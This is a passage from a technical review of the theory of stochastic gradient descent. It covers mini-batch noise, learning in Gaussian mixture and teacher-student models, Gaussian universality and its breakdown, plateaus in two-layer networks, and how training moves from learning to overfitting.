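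Persistence makes the noise much stronger. For persistent SGD with α = 8, b = 0.2, τ = 2 and η = 0.05, the effective temperature is about 0.2, while the estimate for ordinary SGD at these settings is about 0.015. The effective temperature of persistent SGD rises further as τ increases. Mignacco and Urbani explain that when a batch lasts long enough, the weights settle near the minimum of the loss on that batch alone, so new examples look atypical and produce large gradients. The plot is straight only for time differences longer than about bτ, the time over which the batch changes.

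### Two runs with different mini-batches

If the clusters are separable and λ = 0, the squared hinge loss can reach zero. The corrections and the noise then vanish and the effective temperature is zero, so it can't show how noisy the earlier training was. Mignacco and Urbani therefore start two runs from the same weights on the same data, but with different random mini-batches, and calculate the distance

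δ(t) = |w₁(t) − w₂(t)|/√d.

With full batches, the two runs are identical and δ stays at zero. With mini-batches, they reach different classifiers, both of which fit the training set with the required margin. At α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5, the final distance increases with τ and is largest at an intermediate b, like the effective temperature. DMFT can describe both runs at once, and its predictions agree with the simulations.

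The support vectors here are the training examples that end exactly at the margin, and each is a constraint that the final weights only just satisfy. In settings with more noise, the runs ended farther apart and had fewer support vectors, down from roughly 30% of the training set to roughly 20%. Fewer constraints therefore limited further movement of the weights. Slower training is unlikely to explain this, because each run continued until its gradient was almost zero.

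Mignacco and Urbani call such solutions wider and expect them to be more robust to perturbations. This is plausible, but they don't report whether classifiers with fewer support vectors have lower test errors. Counting constraints isn't enough to decide this. The max-margin classifier for two clusters depends only on its support vectors, and it generalises worse than a plain average over all the examples.

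### Batch size in linear regression

Linear regression allows a more precise test because the final error has an explicit formula. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) apply the correlation-response relation to the error peak at α = 1. They use a linear teacher with label noise of variance σ² and a student that trains on random batches with a very small learning rate.

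For α above 1 and no penalty, the effect of a push on the weights fades, and they find that the fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds. The mean squared error on new noisy labels ends at

σ²(1 + bχ), with χ = 1/(b(α − 1)),

where χ is now the total response after unlimited time. As α falls towards 1, χ diverges, and so does the error. At α = 1 the error never settles and grows as √(bt).

For α below 1, where part of every push remains forever, the theorem fails. The final error is

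(1 − α)(r + R) + σ²/(1 − α),

where r is the variance of the teacher's weights and R that of the initial student weights. Li and Goldenfeld compare the lasting response to a current in a superconductor, which flows without a driving voltage. They argue that this memory explains why a student with many more weights than examples can generalise well while fitting its training set perfectly. The formula supports only part of this. As α falls, the student does absorb less label noise, but the first term grows, because the student also keeps more of its initial weights.

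The batch fraction b cancels out of both final errors. Without a penalty, b appears only in the product bt, so smaller batches only slow training. Li and Goldenfeld write that, with a penalty, SGD noise helps the student escape sharp minima and reach flatter regions that generalise better.

Their equations suggest a simpler explanation. The final error depends on b and λ only through λ/b, so full-batch training with the penalty λ/b gives the same final error. The regularised loss also has a single minimum, so there is no sharp minimum to escape. And as the learning rate goes to zero, the mini-batch noise in ordinary SGD vanishes.

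Smaller batches can lower or raise the final error. With α = 2, σ² = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and teacher weights of variance 1, the final error, excluding unavoidable label noise, is 0.171 with full batches. It falls to 0.148 at b = 0.25, where λ/b equals the best ridge penalty of 0.2, and rises to 0.176 at b = 0.1, where the penalty is too strong. If λ is already tuned, using a smaller batch does not reduce the error.

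### A rough landscape

Noise has a clearer benefit when full-batch training gets stuck. Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021), in *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, study phase retrieval, a problem from optics in which measurements lose the sign or phase of a signal. The label is y = |u|, where u is the teacher's output, and the student minimises

Σ ¼(h_μ² − u_μ²)²

with the length of its weight vector fixed at that of the teacher's. Only w* and −w* generalise perfectly, but the loss has many other minima. The best known algorithm for this problem finds the teacher when α exceeds 1.13. Gradient descent from random weights needs a value of about 6 at comparable sizes.

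The experiment used 500 random datasets with α = 3, d = 1,000 and η = 0.01, and the student started each run with an overlap of 0.2 with the teacher. By t = 1,000, the training loss had fallen below 10⁻⁷ in 9% of the full-batch runs, 30% of the ordinary SGD runs with b = 0.5, and 99% of the persistent SGD runs with b = 0.5 and τ = 1. Neither of the earlier confounders can explain these differences, because the update divides the batch gradient by b, so all three methods move at the same average speed, and there is no ridge penalty for a smaller batch to strengthen.

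The covariance formula suggests why the noise helps. At a poor minimum, the gradients of individual examples are nonzero but sum to zero, so leaving out half of the examples moves the weights. At the teacher's weights, every example has zero gradient, so no batch can move the student away. Ordinary SGD with η = 0.01 draws a new batch a hundred times per unit of time, and most of these disturbances average out, whereas a persistent batch pushes the weights in the same direction for longer.

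Too much persistence delays recovery because the batch changes too slowly. Mignacco and colleagues found the best results at intermediate values of both τ and b. An intermediate strength also worked best for Langevin noise with a fixed temperature. But they had to switch this noise off at t = 700 to let the student settle, whereas SGD noise disappears by itself at the solution. When training starts with a larger overlap, their DMFT equations reproduce the average curves for full-batch training, persistent SGD and Langevin noise, so the behaviour is not an artefact of finite d or η.

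The landscape is rough even close to the teacher. In full-batch runs on one dataset at α = 2, some students that started with an overlap above 0.6 got stuck, while others that started below 0.6 recovered the teacher completely. Early stopping would not have helped the ones that got stuck. Replacing the fixed length with a ridge penalty gave qualitatively the same results.

Mini-batches improve generalisation here by making training succeed, not by preventing overfitting. The labels contain no noise, so a student that reaches zero training loss also has zero test error. Two-cluster training has a convex loss, so it succeeds without mini-batch noise. This noise may matter less for large neural networks than for phase retrieval, since such networks usually have whole regions of weights that fit the training set and generalise well, as Mignacco and colleagues point out.

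Noise may also reduce the amount of data needed for training. In simulations at α = 2.5 with up to 2,500 dimensions, persistent SGD typically recovered the teacher from random initial weights, while full-batch training remained stuck. Urbani (2023), in *Statistical physics of stochastic gradient descent*, reports a similar result for a related problem in which each label is a random quadratic function of the signal. Full-batch gradient descent recovers the signal only above α ≈ 2.27, and SGD has a lower threshold. Urbani estimates both thresholds numerically by fitting a power law to the recovery time, which grows rapidly as α approaches the threshold from above.

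## Unequal directions, many classes and non-Gaussian data

The equations for m and q assume that noise is equally strong in every direction, which is rarely true of real inputs. In images of handwritten digits, for example, pixels near the centre vary a lot, while those in the corners are almost always blank. When the noise is unequal, m and q no longer determine their own rates of change, even if training uses each example only once.

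### Why m and q stop being enough

Take two clusters again, but let the noise around each centre have a covariance matrix K instead of the same variance Δ in every direction. The label times the output, yh, is then normal with mean m and variance

B = w·Kw/d,

and the test error is ½ erfc(m/√(2B)). For online training with the logistic loss, the equation for the overlap becomes

dm/dt = η[A − (A − C) v*·Kw/d],

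where A and C are again the averages of s(yh) and of its square. With round noise, the last factor is just Δm. Otherwise v*·Kw/d is a new unknown. Its rate of change contains v*·K²w/d, whose rate of change contains v*·K³w/d, and so on. The variance B starts a similar chain with w·K²w/d. If the noise has only a few different variances, one can stop the chain by tracking m and q separately for each of them. With a continuous range of variances, the chain never ends.

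Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi avoid this problem by following every eigenvector of the covariance. Let u_i be these perpendicular unit vectors, and define

m_i = (w·u_i)(v*·u_i), q_i = (w·u_i)².

The averages of m_i and q_i over all d directions are m and q. Suppose that class c makes up a fraction p_c of the data and has noise variance Δ_i^c along u_i. For two classes with opposite centres, their equations in the notation used here are

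dm_i/dt = η Σ_c p_c [(v*·u_i)² A_c − Δ_i^c (A_c − C_c) m_i],

dq_i/dt = η Σ_c p_c [2A_c m_i − 2Δ_i^c (A_c − C_c) q_i + ηΔ_i^c C_c].

Here A_c and C_c are averages within class c. In that class, yh has mean m and variance B_c, which is the average of Δ_i^c q_i over directions. The directions affect one another only through m and B_c.

At d = 1,000 this is a system of 2,000 equations, but directions with the same variances and the same (v*·u_i)² behave alike and can be grouped. A single q_i stays random in an actual run, but the theorem covers averages over many directions, including m, q, B_c and the loss. It bounds their deviation from the prediction by a constant times d^(−ε), for any ε below ½, up to any fixed time. The proof requires the classes' covariance matrices to have the same eigenvectors.

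### Low-noise directions

Suppose that half of the directions have noise variance 0.1 and the other half 0.9, with the centre spread evenly over all of them. A classifier that points along v* has m = 1 and B = 0.5, which gives an error of 0.079. This is the oracle error for round clusters with Δ = 0.5, but here dividing each component of v* by the noise variance in that direction lowers the error to 0.009.

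Online SGD with a small learning rate eventually reaches this better direction. While the weights are near zero, m_i grows at the rate ηA(v*·u_i)², which doesn't depend on the noise, so the weights first point along v*. Later, the second term in the equation for m_i stops the growth, and the weight along u_i settles at a value proportional to (v*·u_i)/Δ_i. It approaches this value at a rate proportional to Δ_i, so the low-noise directions, which help most, take nine times as long to settle as the noisy ones.

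In directions with no noise, the second term vanishes and the weights do not converge. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi study a case in which every variance is 0 or 1. A quarter of the directions have zero variance in both classes, and these contain a quarter of the centre's squared length. The overlap then grows as ln t and the test loss falls as 1/t, much as the training loss does in gradient descent on separable data. The weights turn towards the noise-free part of the centre and end at an angle of 60° to the centre, although the error goes to zero. The proof assumes that the quantities s(yh) concentrate around typical values late in training, and the researchers support this assumption with simulations and a heuristic argument.

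A power law gives a more gradual version of this. Suppose Δ_i = (i/d)^a and (v*·u_i)² = (i/d)^b, with the same covariance for both classes. The lowest possible error is ½ erfc(√(S/2)), where S is the average of (v*·u_i)²/Δ_i over all directions. In the high-dimensional limit, if a is below b + 1, S equals 1/(1 + b − a) and the loss levels off above zero, as it does for round noise. Otherwise S is infinite, and Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi show under further conditions that the loss keeps falling as a power of t. Their simulations at d = 1,000 use a = 1.2 with b = 1.2 and b = 0, for which the error formula gives 0.16 and about 0.00002.

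The largest safe learning rate for squared loss depends on the average variance across directions, which is the average eigenvalue of the covariance. For noiseless linear labels, Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi prove convergence whenever the learning rate η is below 1 divided by the largest such average among the classes. If one direction has variance 100 and the other 999 have variance 1, the average is 1.1, and rates up to about 0.9 are safe. Worst-case analyses use the largest eigenvalue instead of the average, which would limit η to 0.01.

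### More than two classes

With more classes, the equations contain one overlap per class in each direction. The theorem still holds if the number of classes grows as ln d, provided the centres are perpendicular and the loss has a bounded slope. ln d grows slowly, from about 7 at d = 1,000 to about 14 at d = 1,000,000. In simulations of linear regression, though, the predicted loss curve remained accurate for 20 classes at d = 1,000 and for 100 classes at d = 100. In the 100-class runs, the overlaps with the centres deviated more from the predictions.

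*Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* gives equations for the end point of training that hold for any fixed number of clusters with any covariances. When the noise is equal in all directions and the clusters are equally common, adding clusters lets a linear classifier fit every example up to a higher sample ratio, because each cluster then contains fewer points.

The same equations show when the lasso penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, does better than a ridge penalty. In the example studied, only 10% of the centre's coordinates are nonzero. The lasso has a clear advantage if the noise in these coordinates is no stronger than in the others, but the two penalties perform about equally well if it is stronger.

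### Groups that share one classifier

Clusters can represent groups of people instead of labels. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) study a linear student that learns online from two such groups with the squared loss. The groups make up fractions ρ and 1 − ρ of the data, with opposite centres and noise variances Δ₊ and Δ₋. Each group's labels come from its own teacher, so one student may be unable to match both teachers. The equations for the squared loss are linear, and Jain and colleagues solve them exactly.

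Suppose first that both groups are centred at the origin. With a small learning rate and zero initial weights, the student converges to a combination of the two teachers, weighted in proportion to ρ√Δ₊ and (1 − ρ)√Δ₋. It therefore ends closer to the teacher of the group with the larger product of size and standard deviation. Early in training, group size matters less, and the loss falls faster on the high-variance group because its inputs are longer, so the same small weights produce larger outputs on them.

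The table gives an example computed from these equations. The majority is 80% of the data and has variance 1, the minority has variance 4, and the cosine between the teachers is 0.9.

| Learning rate × time | Majority loss | Minority loss | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.733 | 0.561 | 0.047 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.434 | 0.047 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.449 | 0.047 | 0.096 |
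| 2 | 0.429 | 0.550 | 0.047 | 0.096 |
| Limit | 0.419 | 0.586 | 0.047 | 0.096 |

The loss curves cross, which Jain and colleagues interpret as a change in the classifier's preference between the groups. They find such crossings over a wide range of variances and group sizes. But in this example the classifier mislabels a constant proportion of each group, and this proportion is twice as high in the minority. The minority's loss rises late in training because the student's outputs become too large on its long inputs. More generally, when both groups are centred at the origin and the initial weights are unrelated to either teacher, the same group has the lower error at all times. A crossing in the loss therefore does not by itself show that the more accurately classified group has changed.

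When the centres are apart, the direction of the weights changes too. A small correlation between the teacher and the line joining the centres makes one label more common in each group, so group membership becomes a shortcut to the label. In one example, the two groups have the same teacher, the squared distance of each centre from the origin is 16, the noise variance is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The shortcut alone classifies 90% of inputs correctly. The student learns the shortcut on a timescale of 0.12 examples per input dimension and the teacher's rule on a timescale of 20. It eventually follows the teacher's rule almost perfectly.

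The losses on the two groups can cross twice when the groups have distant centres, different variances and different teachers. The student first favours the group with more examples and more imbalanced labels, then the group with the higher variance, and finally the group with the larger product of size and standard deviation.

Jain and colleagues tested these predictions with a two-layer network trained to detect whether an image of a digit was rotated. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other, and controlled the variance through brightness. When the brighter group made up only 10% of the data, the network favoured it first and the other group later. On small colour photographs, changing the group sizes had almost no effect until late in training, as the theory predicts. The networks were not linear and the images were not Gaussian, so these results support the order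 of the phases more than their exact timing.

### Why non-Gaussian noise often makes no difference

All these equations assume Gaussian noise. But during training, the noise matters mainly through sums over all d coordinates, such as w·z/√d. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is close to Gaussian if many coordinates contribute and none dominates. Non-Gaussian data may therefore give the same learning curves as Gaussian data with the same means and covariances, a property called universality.

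Gheissari and Jagannath study online SGD on clusters whose noise coordinates are independent and have equal variance. They prove that the order parameters follow the same differential equations as for Gaussian noise. The proof assumes that the noise has enough finite moments (24 are sufficient for logistic regression) and that no coordinate of the initial weights or the cluster centres is much larger than is typical for random vectors. The main difficulty is showing that training doesn't concentrate the weights on a few coordinates.

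This condition on the coordinates is necessary in general. If all the weight lies on one coordinate, the output is a multiple of that input coordinate and stays non-Gaussian however large d is. For phase retrieval, Gheissari and Jagannath give an example in which starting from such weights leads to different equations. With Gaussian inputs, rotating the student and teacher together changes nothing, so it doesn't matter which coordinates the weights lie on.

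Random deviations from the predicted curve can depend on the noise distribution even when the curve does not. If the noise distribution is skewed, the central limit theorem has an error of order 1/√d. This error normally vanishes as d grows, but it matters near a fixed point, where the initial overlap is also of order 1/√d. Gheissari and Jagannath construct such a case with a student that starts almost perpendicular to its teacher. So the time a student takes to escape from a symmetric start may depend on the noise distribution even when the equations do not.

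### Learning curves on images

Pixels in an image are neither independent nor equally variable, so this theorem does not apply to them. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* tests universality directly on two image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes and accessories (Fashion-MNIST). Each collection has 70,000 images of 784 pixels. The tasks are to separate even from odd digits and clothes from accessories, using logistic loss with a ridge penalty of 0.05 for MNIST and 1 for Fashion-MNIST.

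The researchers estimated the mean and covariance of each class from the images and put them into the equations for the final classifier. The predicted test error and training loss agreed well with the measured ones over a range of training-set sizes. The agreement also held when they first passed the images through random nonlinear functions.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison on synthetic data, because the class of even digits contains five different shapes and is clearly not a single Gaussian cluster. Earlier work had used one Gaussian for the whole dataset, with labels from a teacher. That model predicted regression well, but its predictions for logistic classification were considerably off, so describing each class separately matters. Still, the comparison covers only two tasks and only the classifier at the end of training. The theory also needs covariances measured from the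 images, so it can't predict a learning curve before the images are collected.

The best ridge penalty is infinite for balanced clusters with the same round noise, as found earlier, but finite for both image collections. The theory also gives a finite value when the clusters have variances of 0.1 and 0.01. A likely reason is that the plain average is no longer the best estimate of the centre, because examples from the tighter cluster are more precise measurements and should count ten times as much.

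### When the informative direction is not Gaussian

The central limit theorem doesn't apply if the signal lies in a few non-Gaussian directions, because a good classifier puts much of its weight on them. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, build inputs from d independent factors, of which a fixed number depend on the label and the rest are pure noise. They prove that the final classifier's errors match those for Gaussian clusters with the same means and covariances if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The distribution of the other factors doesn't matter.

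Noise distributions with the same variance can give quite different oracle errors. Suppose the only informative factor is √2 y + e, where e has variance 1, and all other factors also have variance 1. If e is Gaussian, this is the mixture with Δ = 0.5, apart from a change of scale, and the oracle error is 0.079. If e is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the factor always has the same sign as the label, so the oracle makes no mistakes.

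For the averaging classifier, the difference in error between Gaussian and two-valued noise depends on the amount of data. The errors are 0.103 and 0.102 respectively at α = 2, and 0.084 and 0.016 at α = 10. With little data, most of the randomness in the output comes from the many noise factors, whose sum is nearly Gaussian. As the classifier improves, more of the randomness comes from e. Agreement with a Gaussian model at one sample size is therefore weak evidence for agreement at larger ones.

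The positive theorem of Gheissari and Jagannath is consistent with this, although it concerns online training. Their condition on the centres spreads the signal over many coordinates that each contribute little, whereas Mai and Liao concentrate it in a few factors.

Squared loss makes corrections that are linear in the output, so the trained weights depend only on the means and covariances of the data. Mai and Liao show that a classifier trained with squared loss on the non-Gaussian data is equivalent to one trained on the matching Gaussian data. The classifier therefore cannot adapt to the shape of the noise, though its error on non-Gaussian test data can still differ from the Gaussian prediction. In an experiment with 800 examples and 200 dimensions, logistic loss was more accurate than squared loss with the best ridge penalty when one of the two informative factors had two-valued noise,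 but not when the noise was Gaussian.

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, give a more general rule for when the output on a new input is Gaussian. They split the trained weights into their average over training sets and a random remainder. The remainder contributes Gaussian noise to the output, so the output is Gaussian exactly when the part produced by the average weights is Gaussian. The rule assumes that the trained weights are approximately Gaussian, and the equations for their average rely on an unproved extension of Gordon's comparison method to non-Gaussian data.

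A Gaussian model that fails can sometimes be corrected. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, study linear predictors trained on random nonlinear features of Gaussian inputs. When the numbers of features and examples both grow as d² and the label depends on only a few directions, the usual Gaussian replacement predicts the wrong error unless both the training loss and the test loss are quadratic. In this regime, the features include squares of the informative coordinates, and the distribution of a square is far from Gaussian. Wen and colleagues prove that keeping a few such non-Gaussian components and replacing only the rest gives correct predictions for a large class of targets.

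### When examples differ in their noise level

Universality can also fail when no single direction is special. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) studies data in which each example has its own noise variance Δ, drawn at random and shared by all its coordinates. The coordinates are then uncorrelated but not independent, since a large value in one makes large values in the others more likely. Summing over the coordinates does not remove the variation in Δ, so |x|²/d differs from one example to the next, whereas for Gaussian clusters with round noise it is nearly the same for every example. A Gaussian model with the same covariance cannot reproduce this variation.

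Adomaityte and colleagues derive equations for the final classifier with the replica method and confirm them in simulations at d = 1,000. They keep the average variance at 1 and place the centres at distance 1 from the origin. The test error is lower for heavy-tailed clusters than for Gaussian ones, because a few very distant points account for much of the variance and most points lie closer to their centre than in a Gaussian cluster. One distribution in this family has the tails of a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. Its oracle error is 0.115, compared with 0.159 for Gaussian clusters.

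This benefit depends on the distance between the clusters. With the centres three times as far apart, only rare large deviations cause mistakes, and the same calculation gives an error of 0.0066 for the heavy-tailed clusters and 0.0013 for the Gaussian ones. Heavy tails are also harmful when they make the variance infinite. Mixing points from such a distribution into Gaussian clusters raised the test error for both squared and logistic loss.

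The best ridge penalty is again finite for balanced heavy-tailed clusters, and it grows without limit as the distribution approaches a Gaussian. A plain average gives the noisiest examples too much influence, as it does for clusters of unequal variance.

The tails do not affect the average training loss ½(y − h)² when the labels are random and there is no penalty. For α above 1, this loss is (α − 1)/(2α) for any distribution of Δ, even one with an infinite mean. A linear student with d weights can fit d of the n random labels, which leaves a fraction 1 − 1/α of their squared length. The proportion of training examples that the student misclassifies still depends on the distribution of Δ.

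## From linear classifiers to networks with hidden units

A linear classifier cannot solve some tasks, whatever the loss, penalty or stopping time. Suppose inputs labelled +1 come from two clusters centred at ±v₁/√d, and inputs labelled −1 from two clusters centred at ±v₂/√d, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and have squared length d. Any classifier whose boundary is a hyperplane through the origin mislabels half the inputs, because it gives opposite labels to the two clusters in each pair. The best rule labels x as +1 when |v₁·x| is larger than |v₂·x|, and as −1 otherwise. Its error is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1/√(2Δ). For Δ = 0.1, the error is 0.025.

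A small network can represent this rule. Each hidden unit applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results. Four ReLU units, which use the function max(0, h), are enough to compute |v₁·x| − |v₂·x|. Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues derived online equations for small networks on clusters arranged like this in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2021). Networks with a few hidden units came close to the oracle error with a number of examples proportional to d. Extra units sped up training but did not lower the final error.

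Fixed-feature methods, which include kernel methods, failed on the same task. They apply a fixed nonlinear transformation to the inputs and train only a linear classifier on the result. The best rule here depends on products of pairs of input coordinates, of which there are 500,500 at d = 1,000. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) note in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* that fixed-feature methods need about d² examples to learn the quadratic part of a target. A network that adapts its hidden weights has to find only two directions.

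### From two numbers to two matrices

Let the student have M hidden units with weight vectors w_k, and the teacher M* units with weight vectors w*_n. On an input x, these units receive h_k = w_k·x/√d and u_n = w*_n·x/√d. The student's output is

ŷ = Σ a_k g(h_k),

where g is the nonlinear function and the a_k are the second-layer weights. The teacher's output has the same form, and the label y may include noise of variance σ². Since the outputs are numbers, not classes, the test error in this section is half the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs, unless stated otherwise.

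The overlap and the squared norm now become matrices:

m_kn = w_k·w*_n/d, q_kl = w_k·w_l/d.

For the squared loss, an online update changes w_k by (η/√d) f_k x, with f_k = (y − ŷ) a_k g′(h_k). Repeating the derivation for the linear student gives

dm_kn/dt = η E[f_k u_n],

dq_kl/dt = η E[f_k h_l + f_l h_k] + η² E[f_k f_l].

These equations still close because all the h_k and u_n are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by the two matrices and the teacher's fixed overlaps. If the second layer also learns, each a_k has its own equation. When the student and teacher have four units each and d = 784, there are 26 changing overlaps, compared with 3,136 first-layer weights in the student.

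In their 1995 work on this system, Saad and Solla used the sigmoidal function g(h) = erf(h/√2), for which all the averages have closed formulas.

### The plateau

In these equations, unlike those for a linear student, the error falls quickly, stays almost constant for a long time, and then falls again. During the pause, called the plateau, all the student's hidden units have nearly the same weights.

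The smallest example has two student units and two perpendicular teacher units, with every second-layer weight equal to 1. For a small learning rate, the plateau is at m_kn = 1/√6 and q_kl = 1/3 for all pairs. The cosine between any student unit and any teacher unit is 0.707, so both student units point midway between the two teacher vectors and have not yet learned how the teacher units differ, only what they have in common. The error formula gives 0.012, compared with 0.333 for a student that always outputs zero.

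To leave the plateau, each student unit has to specialise in a different teacher unit. Two identical units receive identical updates, so if the overlaps start exactly equal, the solution of the equations stays on the plateau forever. In a simulation, small random differences between the initial overlaps eventually end the plateau. Its length grows as ln d, so it roughly doubles when d increases from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

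Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* that even the Bayes-optimal solution is unspecialised when there are few examples, so an unspecialised student does not always mean that training has failed.

One might expect a wider student to escape sooner, since more units have a chance of starting close to a teacher unit. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) test this in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, where g(h) = h² and the network averages its units. The best learning rate turns out to be proportional to M. With that choice, the relative fall in the loss during the plateau is

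4ε² (e^(16t/M*) − 1)/(1 + 2/M* − M/(M + 2)),

where ε is the typical initial overlap, about 1/√d. The student's width M doesn't appear in the exponent. With M* = 3 and d = 10,000, extrapolating the formula to the moment when the loss has halved shows that 30 units get there only about 5% sooner than 3 units. The length of the plateau depends mainly on the number of units in the teacher.

When the width grows in proportion to d, the overlap matrices become infinitely large. Zhou and colleagues therefore follow averages of powers of the overlaps, for a student and teacher of equal width. Early in training, two kinds of average suffice, and the student learns the linear part of the teacher's function first and then the quadratic part. Individual units specialise only after that. The researchers found no small closed set of equations for this stage, but they could estimate when it begins. At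 a fixed learning rate, specialisation begins after roughly d^2.5 examples for tanh units and d³ for ReLU units, ignoring logarithmic factors. Simulations with up to 560 units and 560 input dimensions closely matched their general formula. A wide student's error can therefore fall for a long time before any of its units resembles one of the teacher's.

### Extra units and the noise floor

After specialisation, label noise and a fixed learning rate leave some error, as they do for a linear student. Goldt and colleagues asked how this noise floor depends on the student's width. They gave the student L more hidden units than the teacher and trained only the first layer, with all second-layer weights fixed at 1. For sigmoidal units and a small learning rate, the final error is

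(ησ²/2π)(L + M*/√3).

When the teacher has two hidden units, a student with five ends training with 3.6 times the error of a student with two. The formula matched individual training runs at d = 784.

Each superfluous unit adds 1 to the bracket, while each useful unit adds only 1/√3. The superfluous units have nothing to learn, so their weights stay near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and random changes in the weights affect the output most.

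The final error of a network of M linear units is Mησ²/(4 − 2Mη), the same as that of a single linear unit with learning rate Mη. A sum of linear units is itself linear, so the extra units add no new functions and only make each step larger. In sigmoidal networks, the error still rose with width before levelling off, even when the learning rate was lowered to 1/M.

When both layers learned, the final error in sigmoidal networks instead fell with width, and for a one-unit teacher it is proportional to 1/M. Several student units specialise in the same teacher unit, and their second-layer weights add up to the teacher's. In a run with five student units and two teacher units, two student units learned one teacher unit and three learned the other. The student averages several noisy copies of the same unit, which reduces the noise. In linear and ReLU networks, the final error did not depend on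 width when both layers learned.

Goldt and colleagues also trained a linear network with its second-layer weights fixed at 1/M, and it did better than when both layers were trained. The resulting weights were also a fixed point of two-layer training, but SGD did not reach it from small random weights. Training more of the weights can therefore lead to a worse solution, even when a better one is available.

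All these results concern noise in online learning, not overfitting. Replacing the Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits, still labelled by the teacher, left the relation between width and error unchanged. Using a large but finite training set with nonlinear units also left it unchanged. But with smaller training sets, students wider than the teacher had the lowest final error.

Veiga and colleagues study a network that averages the outputs of its M hidden units, so every second-layer weight is 1/M. With learning rate η, the useful part of an update is proportional to η/M and the noise part to (η/M)². Width and learning rate therefore matter only through the ratio η/M, which acts as the effective learning rate. If the width grows with the input dimension d as d^κ and the learning rate shrinks as d^(−δ), the sum κ + δ determines the outcome.

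| Value of κ + δ | Outcome of online training | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Noise vanishes and the error can go to zero, even with noisy labels | about d^(1 + κ + δ) |
| 0 | The error settles at a level proportional to the learning rate and the label noise | about d |
| Between −½ and 0 | Noise dominates and the overlap with the teacher stays at its initial value | no useful learning |
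| Below −½ | The theorem does not guarantee deterministic equations | unknown |

Saad and Solla studied the case κ = δ = 0. The case above 0 includes the mean-field theory of very wide networks, which earlier researchers developed separately. In simulations with eight student units, four teacher units and δ = ½, the final error fell as a power of d, with fitted exponents between −0.46 and −0.50, close to the predicted −½. At d = 1,000, however, this choice of δ requires about 32 times as many examples as a fixed learning rate.

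### Sharing weights between positions

Besides adding units, a designer can force them to share weights. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. A locally connected network takes the same patches as input but learns separate weights for each position. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) train both networks on labels from a convolutional teacher. The input has P positions with d features each, and they use each training example only once.

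If the features at different positions are uncorrelated, weight sharing speeds up learning by a factor of exactly P. The locally connected student goes through the same sequence of errors but needs P times as many examples, because each of its kernels learns from only one position per example. A convolutional student needs a number of examples proportional to d if its kernel is the same size as the teacher's, but about d ln d if its kernel is larger. A larger kernel can match the teacher's at several shifts, and the student has to leave a plateau before it settles on one. Mori and Weber derived the factor P analytically and found the d and d ln d scalings by solving their equations numerically.

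Real images have correlations between positions, which reduce the advantage of sharing weights. With noisy labels and a small learning rate, errors at different positions are uncorrelated in the locally connected student but add up in the convolutional one. For six positions with correlation 0.5 and a teacher of unit weight variance, the model's formulas give the convolutional student a noise floor 3.2 times as high as the locally connected student's.

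This comparison uses the same learning rate for both students. When each student uses the best constant rate for its run length, the locally connected student performs better on short runs with strong correlations, and the convolutional student performs better on long ones. Comparing two architectures at a single learning rate can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

### Learning first, overfitting later

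Online equations cannot describe overfitting. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) train a wide network repeatedly on the same n examples, using full-batch gradient flow on the squared loss. The network averages M hidden units, each with a first-layer weight vector of length 1. They train both layers, starting every second-layer weight at the same value a. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels depend on a single hidden direction through a nonlinear function φ, plus noise of variance τ².

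They first let n and d grow together, as usual, and then increase the width M while holding r = n/(Md), the number of examples per first-layer weight, fixed. In their main examples r = 0.3, so the network has more than enough weights to fit the noise.

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) applies to this network, but its exact equations are too complicated to solve for large M. For a given example, the difference between label and output is a function of all the weights, and it is random because the example is. Montanari and Urbani approximate this function with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and the same covariance between any two settings of the weights. Because all the hidden units start out statistically alike, four functions of time then describe the network, whatever its width. The approximation is not exact for real networks, but its predicted curves matched simulations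 of two-layer networks trained with SGD at d = 200 well.

The size of the second-layer weights determines whether the network can overfit. A theorem that Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 implies that a network of this kind can fit pure noise only if its average second-layer weight is at least of order √M. If the weights start at order 1, training has to enlarge them first, which takes a long time in a wide network. Training therefore has three stages.

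| Training time | Second-layer weights a | Overlap v with the hidden direction | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Stay of order 1 | Grows to order 1 | Training and test error fall together |
| Between 1 and M | Grow, but stay far below √M | Changes slowly | Training error falls slowly, test error is roughly constant |
| Order M and later | Reach order √M | Falls to order 1/√M | Training error goes to zero, test error rises |

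In the first stage, a and v are enough to describe the network:

dv/dt = r a (1 − v²)[φ̂′(v) − a v h′(v²)],

da/dt = r[φ̂(v) − a h(v²)].

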